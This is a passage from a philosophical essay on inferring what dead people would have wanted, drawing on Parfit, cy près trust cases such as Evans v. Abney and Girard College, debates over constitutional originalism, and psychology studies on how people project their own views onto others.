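Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, compares the wife's promise with a promise never to give a friend cigarettes, even if he begs. You can refuse him without supposing that he has become somebody else, because addiction clouds his judgement. But Parfit supposes that the middle-aged landowner is thinking clearly. Most of us believe that a person of sound mind can always release someone from a promise made to him, even a promise not to accept the release. So the wife's refusal makes sense only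 if she regards the younger and older man as different people, and she may feel that she has obligations to both.

In *Parfit and the Russians*, Beck (1989) objects that this reasoning also undermines the young man's plan. Parfit assumes that nobody can bind another person by his own promise. If the landowner is too different from the young man to release the wife, then the young man was giving away somebody else's inheritance. The wife will also have changed after twenty years, and she may no longer be the self who promised. Even if neither has changed completely, she made her promise to a whole person, not just to a socialist. The landowner keeps some of that person's memories, traits and projects, so he may also keep some power to release her. Beck thinks it is unclear whether this cancels what remains of her obligation.

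These objections cast doubt on whether the young man's wish binds anyone, but what he wanted is still clear. In the 1984 version of the story, which Beck quotes, he calls the man he may become his "corrupted later self". He was asking his wife not to treat the loss of his ideals as an improvement.

The young man did not ask her to ignore new facts. Suppose the landowner tells her that peasants in the next district received land without tools or seed and had to sell it to a moneylender within two years. The young man would have wanted to know this, and she might delay the transfer until she could buy ploughs. If the landowner only says that socialism is for boys, she can refuse. She can consider what he reports without letting him judge the young man's ideals, but she should check his story because he wants to keep the estate.

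Making both men better informed might not settle their dispute. In *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, Voorhoeve imagines Paul, a struggling artist who could go to business school and become a successful banker with a banker's values. By his present values, Paul rates his life as an artist 0.8 and the banker's life 0.3, on a scale from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best. If he became the banker, he would rate that life 1. Both judgements are fully informed, and nobody would have forced or manipulated him into changing.

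If we judge by the values Paul would end up with, turning him into a banker does him more good than helping him remain an artist. That ignores his interest in shaping his own values. If we judge by his present values, we would still be measuring the banker's life by an artist's standards years after he had given them up. If we average the two, weighted by how long he holds each, evening classes in art appreciation could count as good for him after thirty years as an artist and ten as a banker, even though he saw no point in them. Voorhoeve concludes that we might do better to measure people's welfare by a list of goods that people with different values can recognise, including the means to maintain or develop the values they want. That list would help a government compare how well off people are, but it wouldn't help the Russian's wife decide what to do.

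### People who never considered the matter

Most people leave no instructions like the Russian's. Steiner's *Meta-Preferences Are Weird* describes meta-preferences as concerning how we would like to learn and grow, and gives the example of a smoker who would prefer not to be one. The smoker has at least thought about which desires he wants to keep, while the conservationist may never have considered whether she wanted anyone to revise her love of forests.

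Her grandchildren could look for indirect evidence in how she changed her mind during her life, such as whether she was grateful to people who corrected her or regretted letting them persuade her. They could also look at how she treated her own parents' wishes. If she sold her mother's house against instructions, saying that her mother would have understood, she may have been willing to allow her grandchildren similar freedom. This evidence is weak, because people often take liberties that they would hate their heirs to take.

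The grandchildren could also imagine asking her, but people's answers to unfamiliar questions often depend on the wording. She would probably say yes to "Should we correct your mistakes?" and no to "Should we replace your wishes with ones we think are wiser?", even though both questions might describe the same plan. If she never thought about the matter and would have answered differently on different days, she had no definite preference for them to discover.

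### How much authority the person's rule has

Under Oesterheld's rule, a person's preference about idealisation takes priority over the idealiser's own ideas about how to improve them. Grill argues in *Respect for what?* that we should respect several parts of a person's will and that preferences about interference have no special priority among them. In John Stuart Mill's example, a man is about to cross an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him. Mill thought we could seize the man without really infringing his liberty, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. Grill replies that the man did choose to cross and that we have some reason to respect even a mistaken choice, but that the man's strong preference for staying alive outweighs that reason.

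Grill also distinguishes a person's *actual* preferences from their *true* ones, which are the actual preferences that are informed and fit together. Both deserve respect, but true preferences deserve more. He changes the example so that the man believes crossing is the only way to save his family from ruin, when in fact they will be ruined even if he gets across. If we counted only how strongly he wants each thing, we might have to let him risk his life for nothing. Giving priority to his true preferences lets us stop him, because his wish to survive doesn't depend on his false belief.

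On this view, the physician's bequest for bleeding the poor deserves some respect as a choice, even if everyone agrees that he would have dropped it. His wish for sick people to recover deserves more. Because a person's true preferences are some of the preferences they actually had, a trustee who follows Grill can set aside the bleeding but can't credit the physician with a love of equality that he never felt.

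Grill denies that preferences about interference should have priority, because people don't always see how those preferences bear on everything else they want. The man on the bridge may dislike being grabbed only because he doesn't know that the bridge is about to collapse. Similarly, the seventeen-year-old's wish that nobody should argue her out of her faith would count alongside her wishes to believe the truth and to treat her children well. Grill would weigh conflicting preferences by their strength, which depends on what a person would give up to satisfy each. If someone would pay $7 to keep a cake and $5 to eat it, they prefer on balance to keep it, by $2. Nobody can run this test on a dead person, so an idealiser could adjust the strengths until she got the answer she wanted.

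Dead people can't refuse to have their preferences idealised, so a limit they set while alive is the closest they can come to refusing. This is a reason to give their preferences about idealisation more weight than Grill gives living people's preferences about interference.

A preference isn't wiser just because it concerns other preferences. A man in the 1950s might have loved another man and prayed every night to stop. His wish to change was a preference about his own desires, like a smoker's wish to stop craving cigarettes, but it may have depended on the belief that he was ill or damned. Had he known more, he might have stopped feeling ashamed of his love and no longer wanted to be rid of it. In that case, an idealiser who automatically favoured his wish to change would be acting on his mistaken belief.

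### Whether to idealise the rule as well

If preferences about idealisation can rest on mistakes, we may need to correct those preferences too, and we would need a rule for doing so. Suppose the conservationist asked her trustees to follow the advice of a particular institute of ecologists, not knowing that it would later get most of its funding from timber companies. Her trustees could follow her rule, which would probably favour the timber companies. They could apply her rule to itself by asking the institute whether to keep trusting it. Or they could use a different rule to check whether she was wrong to trust the institute.

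Write M for a person's rule about how to correct her preferences, and M(M) for the rule she would have after somebody used M to correct M. The rule approves of itself if

M(M) = M.

Whether a rule supports its own use is a weak test of that rule. The institute may well advise the trustees to keep taking its advice. "Never change any of my preferences" also passes, and "correct my factual mistakes" may pass too, if it doesn't itself rest on a factual mistake. Passing the test therefore can't show that a rule is good, or that the person would have chosen it if she had known more.

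Asking what the person thinks of her own rule raises the same problem again. Suppose the seventeen-year-old's parents had to choose between a school that taught her to fear doubt and one that taught her to welcome it. Either school could have given her a rule that met its own standard. We might ask how she would have wanted her attitude to doubt to be formed, but her schooling would have influenced that answer too. Eventually we would run out of views to consult, because hardly anyone has thought about how other people should correct their views about correction.

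Her history settles part of this, because she went to one of the schools and we are interpreting her vow, not the vow of a girl who went to the other. An idealiser should therefore find out what the real girl thought about doubt *before* imagining any changes to her, because the changed girl would probably approve of the changes, as a victim of brainwashing would.

The idealiser could then correct only the factual mistakes in the girl's rule that she would have recognised as mistakes. Likewise, the conservationist's trustees could stop consulting the institute, since she presumably chose it because she thought it would protect forests. Somebody other than the past person has still chosen this rule, so it doesn't end the regress. Its advantage is that most people would probably accept it, and anyone who would not may have said so, as Dostoevsky did about Christ.

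## Old wishes in changed circumstances: trusts and constitutions

The conservationist made no mistake in trusting her institute of ecologists, which was still independent when she wrote her will. Even someone who has all the facts right can leave instructions that go wrong when conditions change. Her trustees would fail her if they obeyed the institute now, but if they ignored her will altogether, they would abandon the forests too. To do what she wanted, they have to work out what her instruction was for.

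For centuries, courts have decided what dead donors would have wanted done with their charitable trusts, which set aside money or land for a public purpose, often for ever. Judges normally have to give written reasons, so we can compare the evidence they cite.

### Redirecting a gift whose purpose has failed

Francis Jackson, a Boston abolitionist who died in 1861, left $10,000 for books, newspapers and speeches that would turn public opinion against slavery, and $2,000 to help people who had escaped from it. By 1867, when the highest court in Massachusetts decided a dispute over his will, the Thirteenth Amendment had abolished slavery. His trustees no longer had a reason to campaign against it, but Jackson presumably wouldn't have wanted the money to go to his relatives instead.

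The court applied the doctrine of *cy près*, from an old French phrase meaning "as near as possible". A judge first decides whether the donor's stated purpose has failed, as Jackson's had. The judge then looks for a *general charitable intention*, meaning an aim wider than the particular plan. The court thought Jackson had cared about the welfare of enslaved people as well as about changing the law. Finally, the judge chooses a new purpose close to the old one. The larger fund went to educating and supporting freed people in the South, and the smaller one to poor Black people in and around Boston.

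This is much like what Steve did with the poisoned glass, since the judge keeps the donor's aim and changes the means. But the first step limits the doctrine. In *Girard Estate*, a 1955 case about a Philadelphia will, Judge Bolger explained that a court may not use cy près while the donor's purpose remains possible, practicable and legal, even if the judge can think of a better use for the money. The trustees of a dead donor's fund for play pumps could therefore keep buying them as long as somebody made them. In this traditional form, cy près adapts a wish to later events but does little to correct the donor's own mistakes. The Uniform Trust Code, a model law of 2000 that most American states have adopted in some form, also lets courts act when a purpose becomes wasteful. That might allow a court to stop the purchases, although it is debatable whether something that never worked well has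 *become* wasteful.

The second step gives a judge more freedom. We could describe Jackson's aim as ending slavery, helping Black Americans, making the country fairer or doing good. The more broadly we describe it, the more ways there are to spend his money. If we describe it so narrowly that only the original plan would satisfy it, cy près doesn't apply and the property usually goes to the donor's heirs. According to a standard textbook by Austin Scott, the trust should fail if the donor wanted that one purpose and would presumably have preferred failure to any substitute. So the court has to decide whether the donor would have preferred failure or a substitute, even if he never thought about either.

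### Senator Bacon's park

In the US Supreme Court case *Evans v. Abney* (1970), that answer decided what happened to a public park. In 1911 Augustus Bacon, a US senator from Georgia, made a will that left land to his home city of Macon for a park called Baconsfield, after his wife and daughters had died. Under the will, only white people could use the park, and all seven of its managers had to be white. Bacon wrote that he had "the kindest feeling" for Black people and personal affection for some of them, but he was sure that the races should always be separate "in their social relations" and should not share recreation grounds.

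The city kept the park segregated for some years, then let Black people use it because it believed it could not constitutionally run a segregated park. Several of the managers went to court to have private trustees replace the city, and the Georgia courts agreed. In 1966 the US Supreme Court ruled that Baconsfield was still a public institution, whoever held the title, and was therefore subject to the Fourteenth Amendment, which forbids states to deny anyone the equal protection of the laws.

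Bacon's heirs now wanted the land. Black residents of Macon and the state's attorney general asked the courts to use cy près to strike out the racial restriction and keep the park open to everyone. The Georgia courts refused, pointing out that Bacon had set the land aside for the "sole, perpetual and unending" use of white people, had forbidden any other use under any circumstances, and had explained why. The trial judge found the restriction essential to his plan. In effect, the courts concluded that Bacon would have preferred no park to an integrated one. The trust therefore failed, and the land went to his heirs.

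The U.S. Supreme Court upheld this decision, with two justices dissenting. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that losing such trusts is one drawback of letting dead people control their property. He saw no sign that the Georgia judges had acted out of racial hostility, and thought they had read Bacon's will as they would have read any other.

Bacon's words are clear about his first choice, but the courts needed to know his second. Write S for a segregated park, I for an integrated one, and H for giving the land to his heirs. The will is good evidence that

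S ≻ I and S ≻ H,

where ≻ means that Bacon preferred the first outcome to the second. However strongly he held both preferences, they don't tell us how he ranked I against H. The lawyer for the Black residents told the U.S. Supreme Court that both outcomes went against what Bacon intended, and that nobody could know which he would have preferred. The Georgia court itself remarked that Bacon had apparently never considered what should happen if the trust failed.

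Bacon's explanation counts against the integrated park, because he objected to the races sharing recreation grounds. Justice William Douglas, one of the dissenters, replied that Bacon had also forbidden anyone to sell the land or use it for anything else. Opening the park to both races would carry out more of Bacon's plan than closing it, because white people would still have a park. Douglas also cited a clause giving the city "all remainders and reversions", although the Georgia court thought this concerned only the original transfer from Bacon's family.

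I think Douglas's best argument is that giving the land to the heirs would not keep the races apart. If they built a restaurant on it, they would have to serve Black customers, and if they built flats, they would have to accept Black tenants. So if Bacon wanted the races to stay separate on that land, closing the park would not achieve that. It would help only if his motive was more personal, such as not wanting to have given Macon a park that Black and white people shared, and his will is consistent with either motive.

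The Georgia judges imagined a Bacon who knew that the law now forbade segregated parks but still held his old opinions, and asked what he would choose. They didn't ask whether he would still have believed in segregation if he had known more or heard better arguments, which is the kind of question an idealiser might ask about the cotton planter.

More than Bacon's wishes was also at stake by then, because other people had helped pay for and improve the land the heirs received. In his own dissent, Justice William Brennan described how the city had spent about $46,000 buying out the remaining private interests in the land. In the 1930s, workers paid by the federal government had cleared the undergrowth, dug ponds and built bridges.

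### Stephen Girard's orphans

Stephen Girard, a French-born merchant and banker in Philadelphia, left most of his fortune in 1831 to found a boarding school for "poor white male orphans", with the city as trustee. Unlike Bacon, he did not explain why he restricted it by race. In 1954 two Black boys, William Foust and Robert Felder, applied to Girard College, which rejected them because of their race. The city government took the boys' side and asked the court to interpret the will in the light of 125 years of change in law, education and race relations.

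The boys' supporters found several hints in the will that the restriction was unimportant. Girard had called the pupils "white" only twice, although he wrote "orphans" many times. He had expressly banned clergymen from the school, but not Black children. He also wanted the pupils to learn "facts and things, rather than words or signs", and to become attached to republican institutions. Experts testified that a mixed school would better prepare white pupils for life in a mixed society.

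Judge Bolger rejected all of this. Girard had no need to repeat the whole description every time he mentioned the orphans, since he didn't repeat "poor" or "male" either. Girard also left out racial restrictions when he didn't want them. He gave $6,000 for a schoolhouse for poor white boys, but set no such limit on his gifts to the city's public schools and to an institution for deaf children. As for the experts, Bolger held that a donor has no duty to share other people's ideas about the best education. The school was producing successful graduates, so none of Girard's purposes had failed and cy près could not apply.

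An English court had reached the opposite decision in 1947, in a case about a London hall of residence for students from the British dominions. The founders had restricted the hall to students of European origin, and the court removed the restriction because it was defeating the charity's main purpose of benefiting the Empire. Bolger distinguished the case on the ground that nothing comparable had gone wrong at Girard College.

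Pennsylvania's highest court agreed with him, although Chief Justice Stern (1956), in *Girard Will Case*, admitted that it might seem unfortunate to approve the exclusion of any child because of race. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision in 1957 without relying on what Girard would have wanted. It held that the city board that ran the school was an agency of the state and so could not turn boys away for being Black.

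The Pennsylvania courts responded by replacing the board with thirteen private citizens who could go on excluding Black boys. Girard had asked for white pupils and for the city as trustee, but the courts had decided he could no longer have both. Chief Justice Jones (1958), in *Girard College Trusteeship*, thought the choice between them was easy. Girard had called the college his "primary object", and Jones believed he had chosen the city only because he needed a permanent trustee.

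Justice Michael Musmanno dissented. He replied that trust companies already existed in 1830, and that Girard could also have set up a board that chose its own successors, like Dartmouth College's. Instead, Girard wrote that he trusted his fellow citizens to take special care in electing their councillors. He also provided that if the city broke his terms, the money should go to the state of Pennsylvania and then to the United States. Musmanno concluded that Girard wanted elected officials to be responsible for the school.

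I think Musmanno's evidence answers Jones's claim that the city was just a convenience. Girard used the phrase "primary object" to say that certain income should go to the college before it went to improving the city. The phrase therefore shows that he ranked the college above better streets and docks, but not, as Jones needed, that he ranked an all-white college above one under public control.

A federal appeals court ended the exclusion in 1968. Judge McLaughlin (1968), in *Commonwealth of Pennsylvania v. Brown Opinion*, held that by removing the city and choosing the new trustees, the state courts had again involved the state in discrimination. He added that, given everything known about Girard, it was "inconceivable that in this changed world he would not be quietly happy" to see the school open to all. The first Black pupils entered later that year, according to the National Archives.

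McLaughlin gave no particular evidence for this confident remark, and Girard's will offers little support for it. Girard freed an enslaved woman called Hannah in the will and gave her a pension, but he also bequeathed a Louisiana estate with more than thirty enslaved people on it. Perhaps a man who admired republican institutions and was grateful for his own chances in America would have changed his views. But McLaughlin imagined a Girard who had lived through the following century and adopted its new values, whereas the Georgia courts imagined a Bacon who had only learned that the law was different. If we imagine that Bacon had also lived through the changes after his death, he might be quietly happy about an integrated park.

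McLaughlin did not need to say it either, because his decision rested on the Constitution and would have been the same if Girard had been certain to object. His colleague Judge Francis Van Dusen, who agreed with the result but not with much of the language, observed that by involving the city Girard had taken the risk that the Constitution might change. This explanation does not depend on whether Girard would have approved of the result.

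### What the authors adopted and what they expected

The Fourteenth Amendment, which defeated both men's restrictions, is itself an instruction from people now dead. The states ratified it in 1868. The Congress that proposed it also paid for segregated schools in Washington, so probably many of its members didn't expect the amendment to abolish such schools. In *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), the Supreme Court ruled that the amendment forbids states to segregate public schools.

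One defence of that ruling separates the principle the framers adopted from the applications they expected. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin compared the framers to a father who tells his children not to treat people unfairly. The father has some examples in mind, but he would not say he meant only those. If his children persuade him that something he used to do is unfair, he can accept that his instruction covered it all along. His instruction is a deferential wish, like the giving pledge.

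The comparison works well if we know which standard the authors set. Many politicians of the 1860s distinguished equality in civil rights, such as owning property and making contracts, from what they called social equality. Bacon still used that language in 1911 when he wrote about "social relations". If the authors adopted a principle of equality in *civil* rights, and sharing a classroom was a social matter, then segregated schools were consistent with the principle and not just with their expectations. If they adopted a broader principle against treating any race as inferior, segregated schools violated it. Jackson's will presents the same difficulty, because whoever decides how broadly to state the aim largely decides the case.

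The question is also harder for a constitution than for a will. Jackson was one man, whereas hundreds of legislators voted for the Fourteenth Amendment for different reasons, and there may be no single thing that all of them would have wanted. When a trust fails, the property can go back to the heirs, but a country can't do without a constitution. On the other hand, the living can amend a constitution without pretending that the people who wrote it would have approved. In the United States this normally takes two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states, which is one reason so many arguments about change take place in court.

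### Translating an old text

The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig proposed a method for these arguments in *Fidelity in Translation* (1993). Translating a French idiom word for word can produce nonsense, because the meaning depended on the original setting. Lessig thinks judges make a similar mistake if they apply an old rule in exactly the old way after its setting has changed. In his view, they should first work out what the text meant in its original context, then find the reading that preserves this meaning in the present one.

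Lessig has often illustrated the method with the case of Roy Olmstead, who ran a large bootlegging business in Seattle during Prohibition. Federal agents tapped his telephone lines without entering his property. The Fourth Amendment, ratified in 1791, protects people's "persons, houses, papers, and effects" against unreasonable searches. In 1928 the Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the agents had not searched anything, because they had not trespassed. In 1791, officers who wanted to know what a man said at home more or less had to go there, so a rule against trespass protected his privacy. Once people held private conversations by telephone, the same rule protected much less. Lessig regards Justice Louis Brandeis's dissent as a model of translation, because Brandeis changed how the amendment applied in order to keep the protection. The Court adopted much the same view in 1967.

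Brandeis kept the aim and changed one belief about the circumstances. Lessig also asks for humility, since a translator isn't supposed to improve a text he thinks is bad. The method gets riskier when the changed circumstances are moral opinions. A judge could say that the people of 1868 took white supremacy for granted, that we no longer do, and that a faithful translation should allow for the difference. That may lead to a better constitution, but it replaces one of the framers' values, not just a belief about telephones.

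*Originalists*, who hold that a constitutional provision should keep the meaning it had when people adopted it, distrust this approach. Antonin Scalia, then a Supreme Court justice, argued in *Originalism: The Lesser Evil* (1989) that the main danger in interpretation is that judges will mistake their own preferences for the law. A judge who asks what a provision was "really" for can usually find a purpose he approves of. Scalia thought historical meaning at least gives the judge a standard independent of his own preferences. Michael Klarman, a legal historian who isn't an originalist, raised a related objection to Lessig in *Antifidelity* (1997). A translator has to choose which changes since the founding to take into account. If he includes only a few, he can pick the ones that suit him, and if he includes them all, the founders he imagines no longer differ from us.

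Originalists do translate when technology changes, though. In a case decided in 2001, police had pointed a heat detector at a house from the street to look for lamps used to grow cannabis. Scalia, writing for the Supreme Court, held that this was a search, because otherwise new devices would erode the degree of privacy that people had when the Fourth Amendment was adopted. Brandeis could have written much the same, which suggests that the two sides disagree less about adjusting for new facts than about adjusting for new values, and about who can be trusted to tell the two apart.

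Critics also accuse originalists of using history selectively. The historian Alfred Kelly complained in 1965 about "law-office history", in which lawyers and judges collect the evidence that helps their side and ignore the rest. In *District of Columbia v. Heller* (2008), Scalia and four other conservative justices concluded from the history of the Second Amendment that it protects an individual's right to keep a handgun at home. In dissent, the four more liberal justices examined much of the same history and concluded that the right was connected with service in a militia. Honest historians can disagree too, but their disagreements would be very unlikely to regularly match their views on gun control.

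School segregation led to a similar dispute. Michael McConnell, an originalist, argued in 1995 that the original understanding of the Fourteenth Amendment supports *Brown* after all. He relied largely on debates in Congress in the early 1870s, when majorities voted several times for bills against segregated schools. Klarman replied that those votes came after ratification and that no such ban became law. McConnell may still be right, but by 1995 an originalist had a strong reason to hope so, since hardly anyone would accept a theory of the Constitution under which *Brown* was wrong.

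### Testing whether politics affects interpretation

We can't tell from real cases whether a judge's politics changed the outcome, because nobody knows what the same judge would have decided with different politics, or with the same evidence but a different cause at stake. In an experiment, researchers can change the cause and keep the evidence the same.

In *Do a Law's Policy Implications Affect Beliefs About Its Constitutionality?* (2008), Joshua Furgeson, Linda Babcock and Peter Shane asked law students to decide whether an imaginary tax law was constitutional. All the students received the same legal evidence, but the law raised taxes in one version and cut them in the other. Liberal students were more likely to strike down the tax cut, and conservative students were more likely to strike down the tax rise, even though they all had an incentive to choose the ruling that the legal evidence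 best supported.

Judges may be better than students at resisting this bias. Dan Kahan and colleagues (2016), in *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?*, gave problems about the meaning of statutes to 253 sitting judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public. One problem was whether people who had left reusable water containers in the desert were guilty of littering. In one version the people were helping migrants who had crossed the border illegally, and in another they were building a border fence. Members of the public tended to interpret the law in line with their own cultural values. The judges were as divided as the public on matters such as climate change and legalising marijuana, but neither their views nor the lawyers' noticeably affected their answers. The students were only slightly less biased than the public.

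So the 2008 result may reflect how students reason more than how courts do. But Kahan's judges were deciding whether a container left for later use counts as "discarded", and legal training provides shared ways of reading a word like that. It helps much less with deciding whether Stephen Girard would have been happy in 1968. I expect judges' own views to have more influence there, although Kahan's experiment didn't test this.

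In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (2016), Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn report a different weakness. They gave about thirty US federal judges 55 minutes to decide a realistic appeal from an international war crimes tribunal. Between judges, they varied how sympathetic the defendant was and how favourable the precedent was. The defendant's legally irrelevant characteristics strongly affected the judges' decisions, while the precedent had no detectable effect. Yet in their written reasons the judges discussed the law and did not mention those characteristics. With so few judges, the size of the effect is uncertain. But if the finding is right, a careful opinion about what Bacon or Girard would have wanted can leave out what persuaded its author.

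## How the idealiser's own views enter the result

People who work out what a dead person would have wanted may not know what persuaded them, and so may leave it out of their explanation without meaning to hide it. The same can happen to judges when they write opinions. Oesterheld describes how it can happen when idealising preferences, in a passage headed "Beware motivated idealization".

To idealise a person's values, you imagine them learning facts and hearing arguments, but you can only use the ones you know. Oesterheld points out that you will know the case for your own position best and find it the most convincing. If you had known an equally strong case for another position, you would probably have adopted that one. So the imagined person hears both sides from someone who has already chosen yours, and hears less of the other side.

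He uses himself as an example. He worries about the suffering of wild animals, and is tempted to think that environmentalists who value nature for its own sake would change their minds if they learned about Darwinian evolution and how wild animals live and die. He might even presume that they would come to support destroying habitats. Chen's reader suggested something similar about the conservationist and the cute Earth.

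Oesterheld then imagines the environmentalists idealising *him*. They might decide that he has never thought enough about the beauty of nature, and that if he did, he would stop seeing nature as a tragedy. They could then conclude that leaving nature untouched, or even spreading it to other planets, serves his idealised interests. He admits that enough time in beautiful landscapes might well win him over. But he wouldn't accept this as a fair way to extend his values, because it would strengthen one side's case without giving him new arguments or a balanced view.

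I don't think the two cases can be clearly distinguished by saying that Oesterheld would be giving the environmentalists information while they would only be working on his feelings. Someone who has never spent a week in a rainforest may lack knowledge that matters, much as Sobel thought some lives can only be judged from within. And somebody could work on an environmentalist's feelings while informing her about predators, by showing her a hundred films of animals being eaten alive.

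The mother who thinks everyone would put her son first makes the same mistake as the imagined environmentalists, but her mistake is easier to see. If people spent as much time with every other child in his school as she has spent with him, they would have no reason to favour him.

Oesterheld also looked for evidence against his own prediction. If learning about evolution turned people against conserving nature, it should have had that effect on biologists, but many of them seem to care about conservation, and two popular biology textbooks appear to endorse it. He argues that this may not refute him, because people who already love nature may be more likely to study biology, many biologists may not have thought systematically about nature's moral value, and as far as he can tell neither textbook covers wild animal suffering. These are fair points, but someone determined to keep the prediction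 would have looked for the same ones.

### Motive, projection and ignorance

Much of the "motivated idealization" that Oesterheld describes can occur without a motive, because even a trustee with nothing to gain would know her own arguments best. Her estimate of what a past person would have wanted can go wrong in three ways.

The idealiser may have a motive to prefer one answer. The conservationist's grandchildren want money for kittens, so they are likely to stop asking what their grandmother would have wanted once they reach an answer that lets them have the money.

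The idealiser may *project*, attributing her own views to the other person. A trustee who doesn't care where the money goes might still ask herself what she would want in the donor's place and assume the donor would want it too.

The idealiser may also be *ignorant of the past person's time*. A modern reader of William of Wykeham's statutes might assume he founded his college for the teaching and added the prayers as a courtesy. She could make this mistake without having any opinion about prayer, because she doesn't know how frightening purgatory was to a fourteenth-century bishop.

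A rough formula helps to keep these apart. Suppose we can place the possible answers on a scale. Let S be the idealiser's own view and R the answer she would reach from the evidence about the past person alone. Her estimate E is then

E = (1 − w)R + wS + m,

where w is a number from 0 to 1 for how much she relies on her own view, and m is the push from any motive. Ignorance makes R wrong, projection makes w too large, and a motive adds m. An experimenter can look for projection by changing people's opinions, and for a motive by changing what they stand to gain.

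Ignorance alone can move the estimate in any direction, while projection always moves it towards the idealiser's own view. But the two often occur together, because an idealiser who knows little about the past person has little else to rely on.

### What Jesus would think about taxes

Few past people have left followers as keen to know their opinions as Jesus has. In Ross, Lelkes and Russell (2012), in *How Christians Reconcile Their Personal Political Views*, the researchers asked American Christians what he would think about current politics if he were alive today. They surveyed 1,256 people online, 787 of whom said they were Christian. Participants rated their own views and those of a present-day Jesus from 1 (extremely liberal) to 100 (extremely conservative). The main comparison was between 213 liberals and 261 conservatives:

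| Average rating | Liberals | Conservatives | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own political views | 20.8 | 77.1 | 56.3 |
| Views attributed to Jesus | 27.0 | 72.8 | 45.8 |

People's own ratings correlated at 0.70 with those they gave Jesus, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

If both groups would have reached the same R from the Gospels alone, and neither had a motive, the gap between their estimates would be w times the gap between their own views, and w would be about 0.81. On whether to tax the rich more to help the poor, their estimates differed by 42.6 points and their own views by 44.8, so w would be 0.95 and the Gospels would have had almost no effect on the estimates.

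That is probably too high, because the two groups tend to go to different churches and hear different sermons, so they would not have started from the same R. Some people may also have taken their politics from their idea of Jesus rather than the other way round. Ross and colleagues say that a survey like theirs can't separate these explanations.

What people knew of Christian teaching seemed to restrain them a little from attributing their own views to Jesus. Liberals admitted that he would be more conservative than they were about abortion and gay marriage, and conservatives admitted that he would be more liberal than they were about taxes and immigrants. But each group thought he would go further than they did on the issues where they felt he agreed with them.

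The groups also disagreed about which of his teachings mattered most. Among liberals, 41 per cent thought his teachings on fellowship and care for the less fortunate were more important than those on personal morality, and 9 per cent thought the opposite. Among conservatives, 14 per cent put fellowship first and 21 per cent put morality first. The rest called them equally important. An idealiser can likewise choose which of the wishes in a will mattered most to the person who made it, as Chief Justice Jones did when he decided that Girard cared more about keeping his school all-white than about its public trustees.

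Ross and colleagues suspect that Christians ease the discomfort of disagreeing with Jesus by changing their picture of him. The correlation was indeed stronger among people who said that Christianity was very central to their identity (0.76) than among the others (0.55). But devout people may try harder to bring their politics into line with their faith, which would raise the correlation too.

### Changing the believer's mind

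To find out whether people's own views influence the views they attribute to someone else, researchers need to change people's own views and see whether the attributed ones change too. Epley, Converse and colleagues (2009) did this in *Believers' estimates of God's beliefs are more egocentric*, which reports seven studies. In the first four, some of which used nationally representative samples, believers' positions on social and ethical issues correlated more closely with the positions they attributed to God than with those they attributed to other people.

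The next two studies were experiments. In one, participants gave a speech on camera for or against the death penalty, because arguing for a position tends to make people favour it more. When their own opinions shifted, their estimates of God's opinion shifted similarly, but their estimates of other people's opinions followed less consistently. In the last study, brain areas associated with thinking about oneself were more active when participants considered God's beliefs than when they considered another person's.

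The idea is old. *The faces of God in America*, a more recent study of how believers picture God, quotes the Greek philosopher Xenophanes, who wrote that if horses could draw, they would draw their gods like horses. In a University of Chicago news release, Epley's team contrast beliefs about God with a compass, which points north whichever way you face. They think such beliefs may instead "point people further in whatever direction they are already facing", although people unsure of their own view may still get guidance from what they believe God's view is.

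The experiments are better evidence of projection than the survey about Jesus, because nothing done in the laboratory could have changed God's actual opinions. But believers can reasonably update their view of God's opinion along with their own, because they think God is always right. If a speech persuades a believer that the death penalty is wrong, the believer should conclude that God opposes it. The speech gives the believer no such reason to revise an estimate of what the average American thinks, because the average American can be mistaken.

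An idealiser's subject falls somewhere between the two. We accept that the actual physician could be wrong about fevers, but his fully informed counterpart can't be wrong about any fact, so an idealiser has to give that counterpart her own factual beliefs. This is harmless if she is right about bleeding, but she may do the same with her values, and assume that somebody who knows everything must also share her opinion of how much a pauper matters. I therefore expect people to project their own views more when they estimate what someone *would have* wanted than when they estimate what that person *did* want, though Epley's studies didn't compare these.

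### The good person underneath

People more often say that somebody was kind "deep down" than that they were cruel. Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) studied this habit in three experiments on the *true self*, the self that people suppose lies beneath someone's behaviour. In the first, participants were more likely to see a person's true self in behaviour they considered morally good than in behaviour they considered bad. The second found the same pattern, and that participants' own moral values affected what they took another person's true self to be.

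Researchers have asked people about a Christian man who is attracted to other men but believes that homosexuality is wrong. The description doesn't settle whether the desire or the belief is more truly his. Liberals were more likely to say that the desire belonged to his true self, and conservatives were more likely to say that the belief did.

He is much like the man in the 1950s who loved another man and prayed every night to stop. Most present-day readers will feel that the love expressed his true self and that the prayer came from the society he lived in. They may be right, and one argument for their view doesn't depend on their own values, since his shame may have rested on a false belief that he was ill. But these results suggest that many people would feel the same without any such argument, and that people who disapproved of homosexuality would feel just as sure that the prayer expressed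 his true self.

Other judgments seem to work in the same way. *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* (Newman, De Freitas and Knobe, 2014) starts from earlier findings that whether people approve of someone's behaviour affects their opinions about what that person values and whether the person is happy, is weak-willed or deserves praise. This is a serious problem for an idealiser who uses a past person's aims to decide which of their wishes to correct. She may believe that she has left the aims alone, when her approval has already influenced which aims she attributed to the person.

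Lee and Feldman repeated and extended the 2014 experiments on the true self. *Reply to decision letter #372*, their response to reviewers, reports that the results again supported their first hypothesis, and that participants thought morally neutral changes reflected a person's true self less than good or bad ones did. People seem to think that moral changes of either kind reveal more about a person than a change of taste does, so they don't treat everything bad about a person as superficial.

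Participants in the experiments read short stories about strangers and knew almost nothing else about them. A granddaughter with forty years of memories and a box of letters has more evidence, so she might rely less on her idea of a good person, or she might rely on it more because she loved her grandmother and would like to think well of her. Judge McLaughlin had no such attachment to Stephen Girard, but his remark that Girard would be "quietly happy" about Black pupils at his school is what we would expect from someone trying to see Girard as a good man deep down.

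### Expecting other people to come round

To say that Grandma would have come round is to predict how her opinions would have changed. People make similar predictions about the living. In six studies, Rogers, Moore and Norton (2017) tested the expectation that others will come to share one's views, which they call the *belief in a favourable future*.

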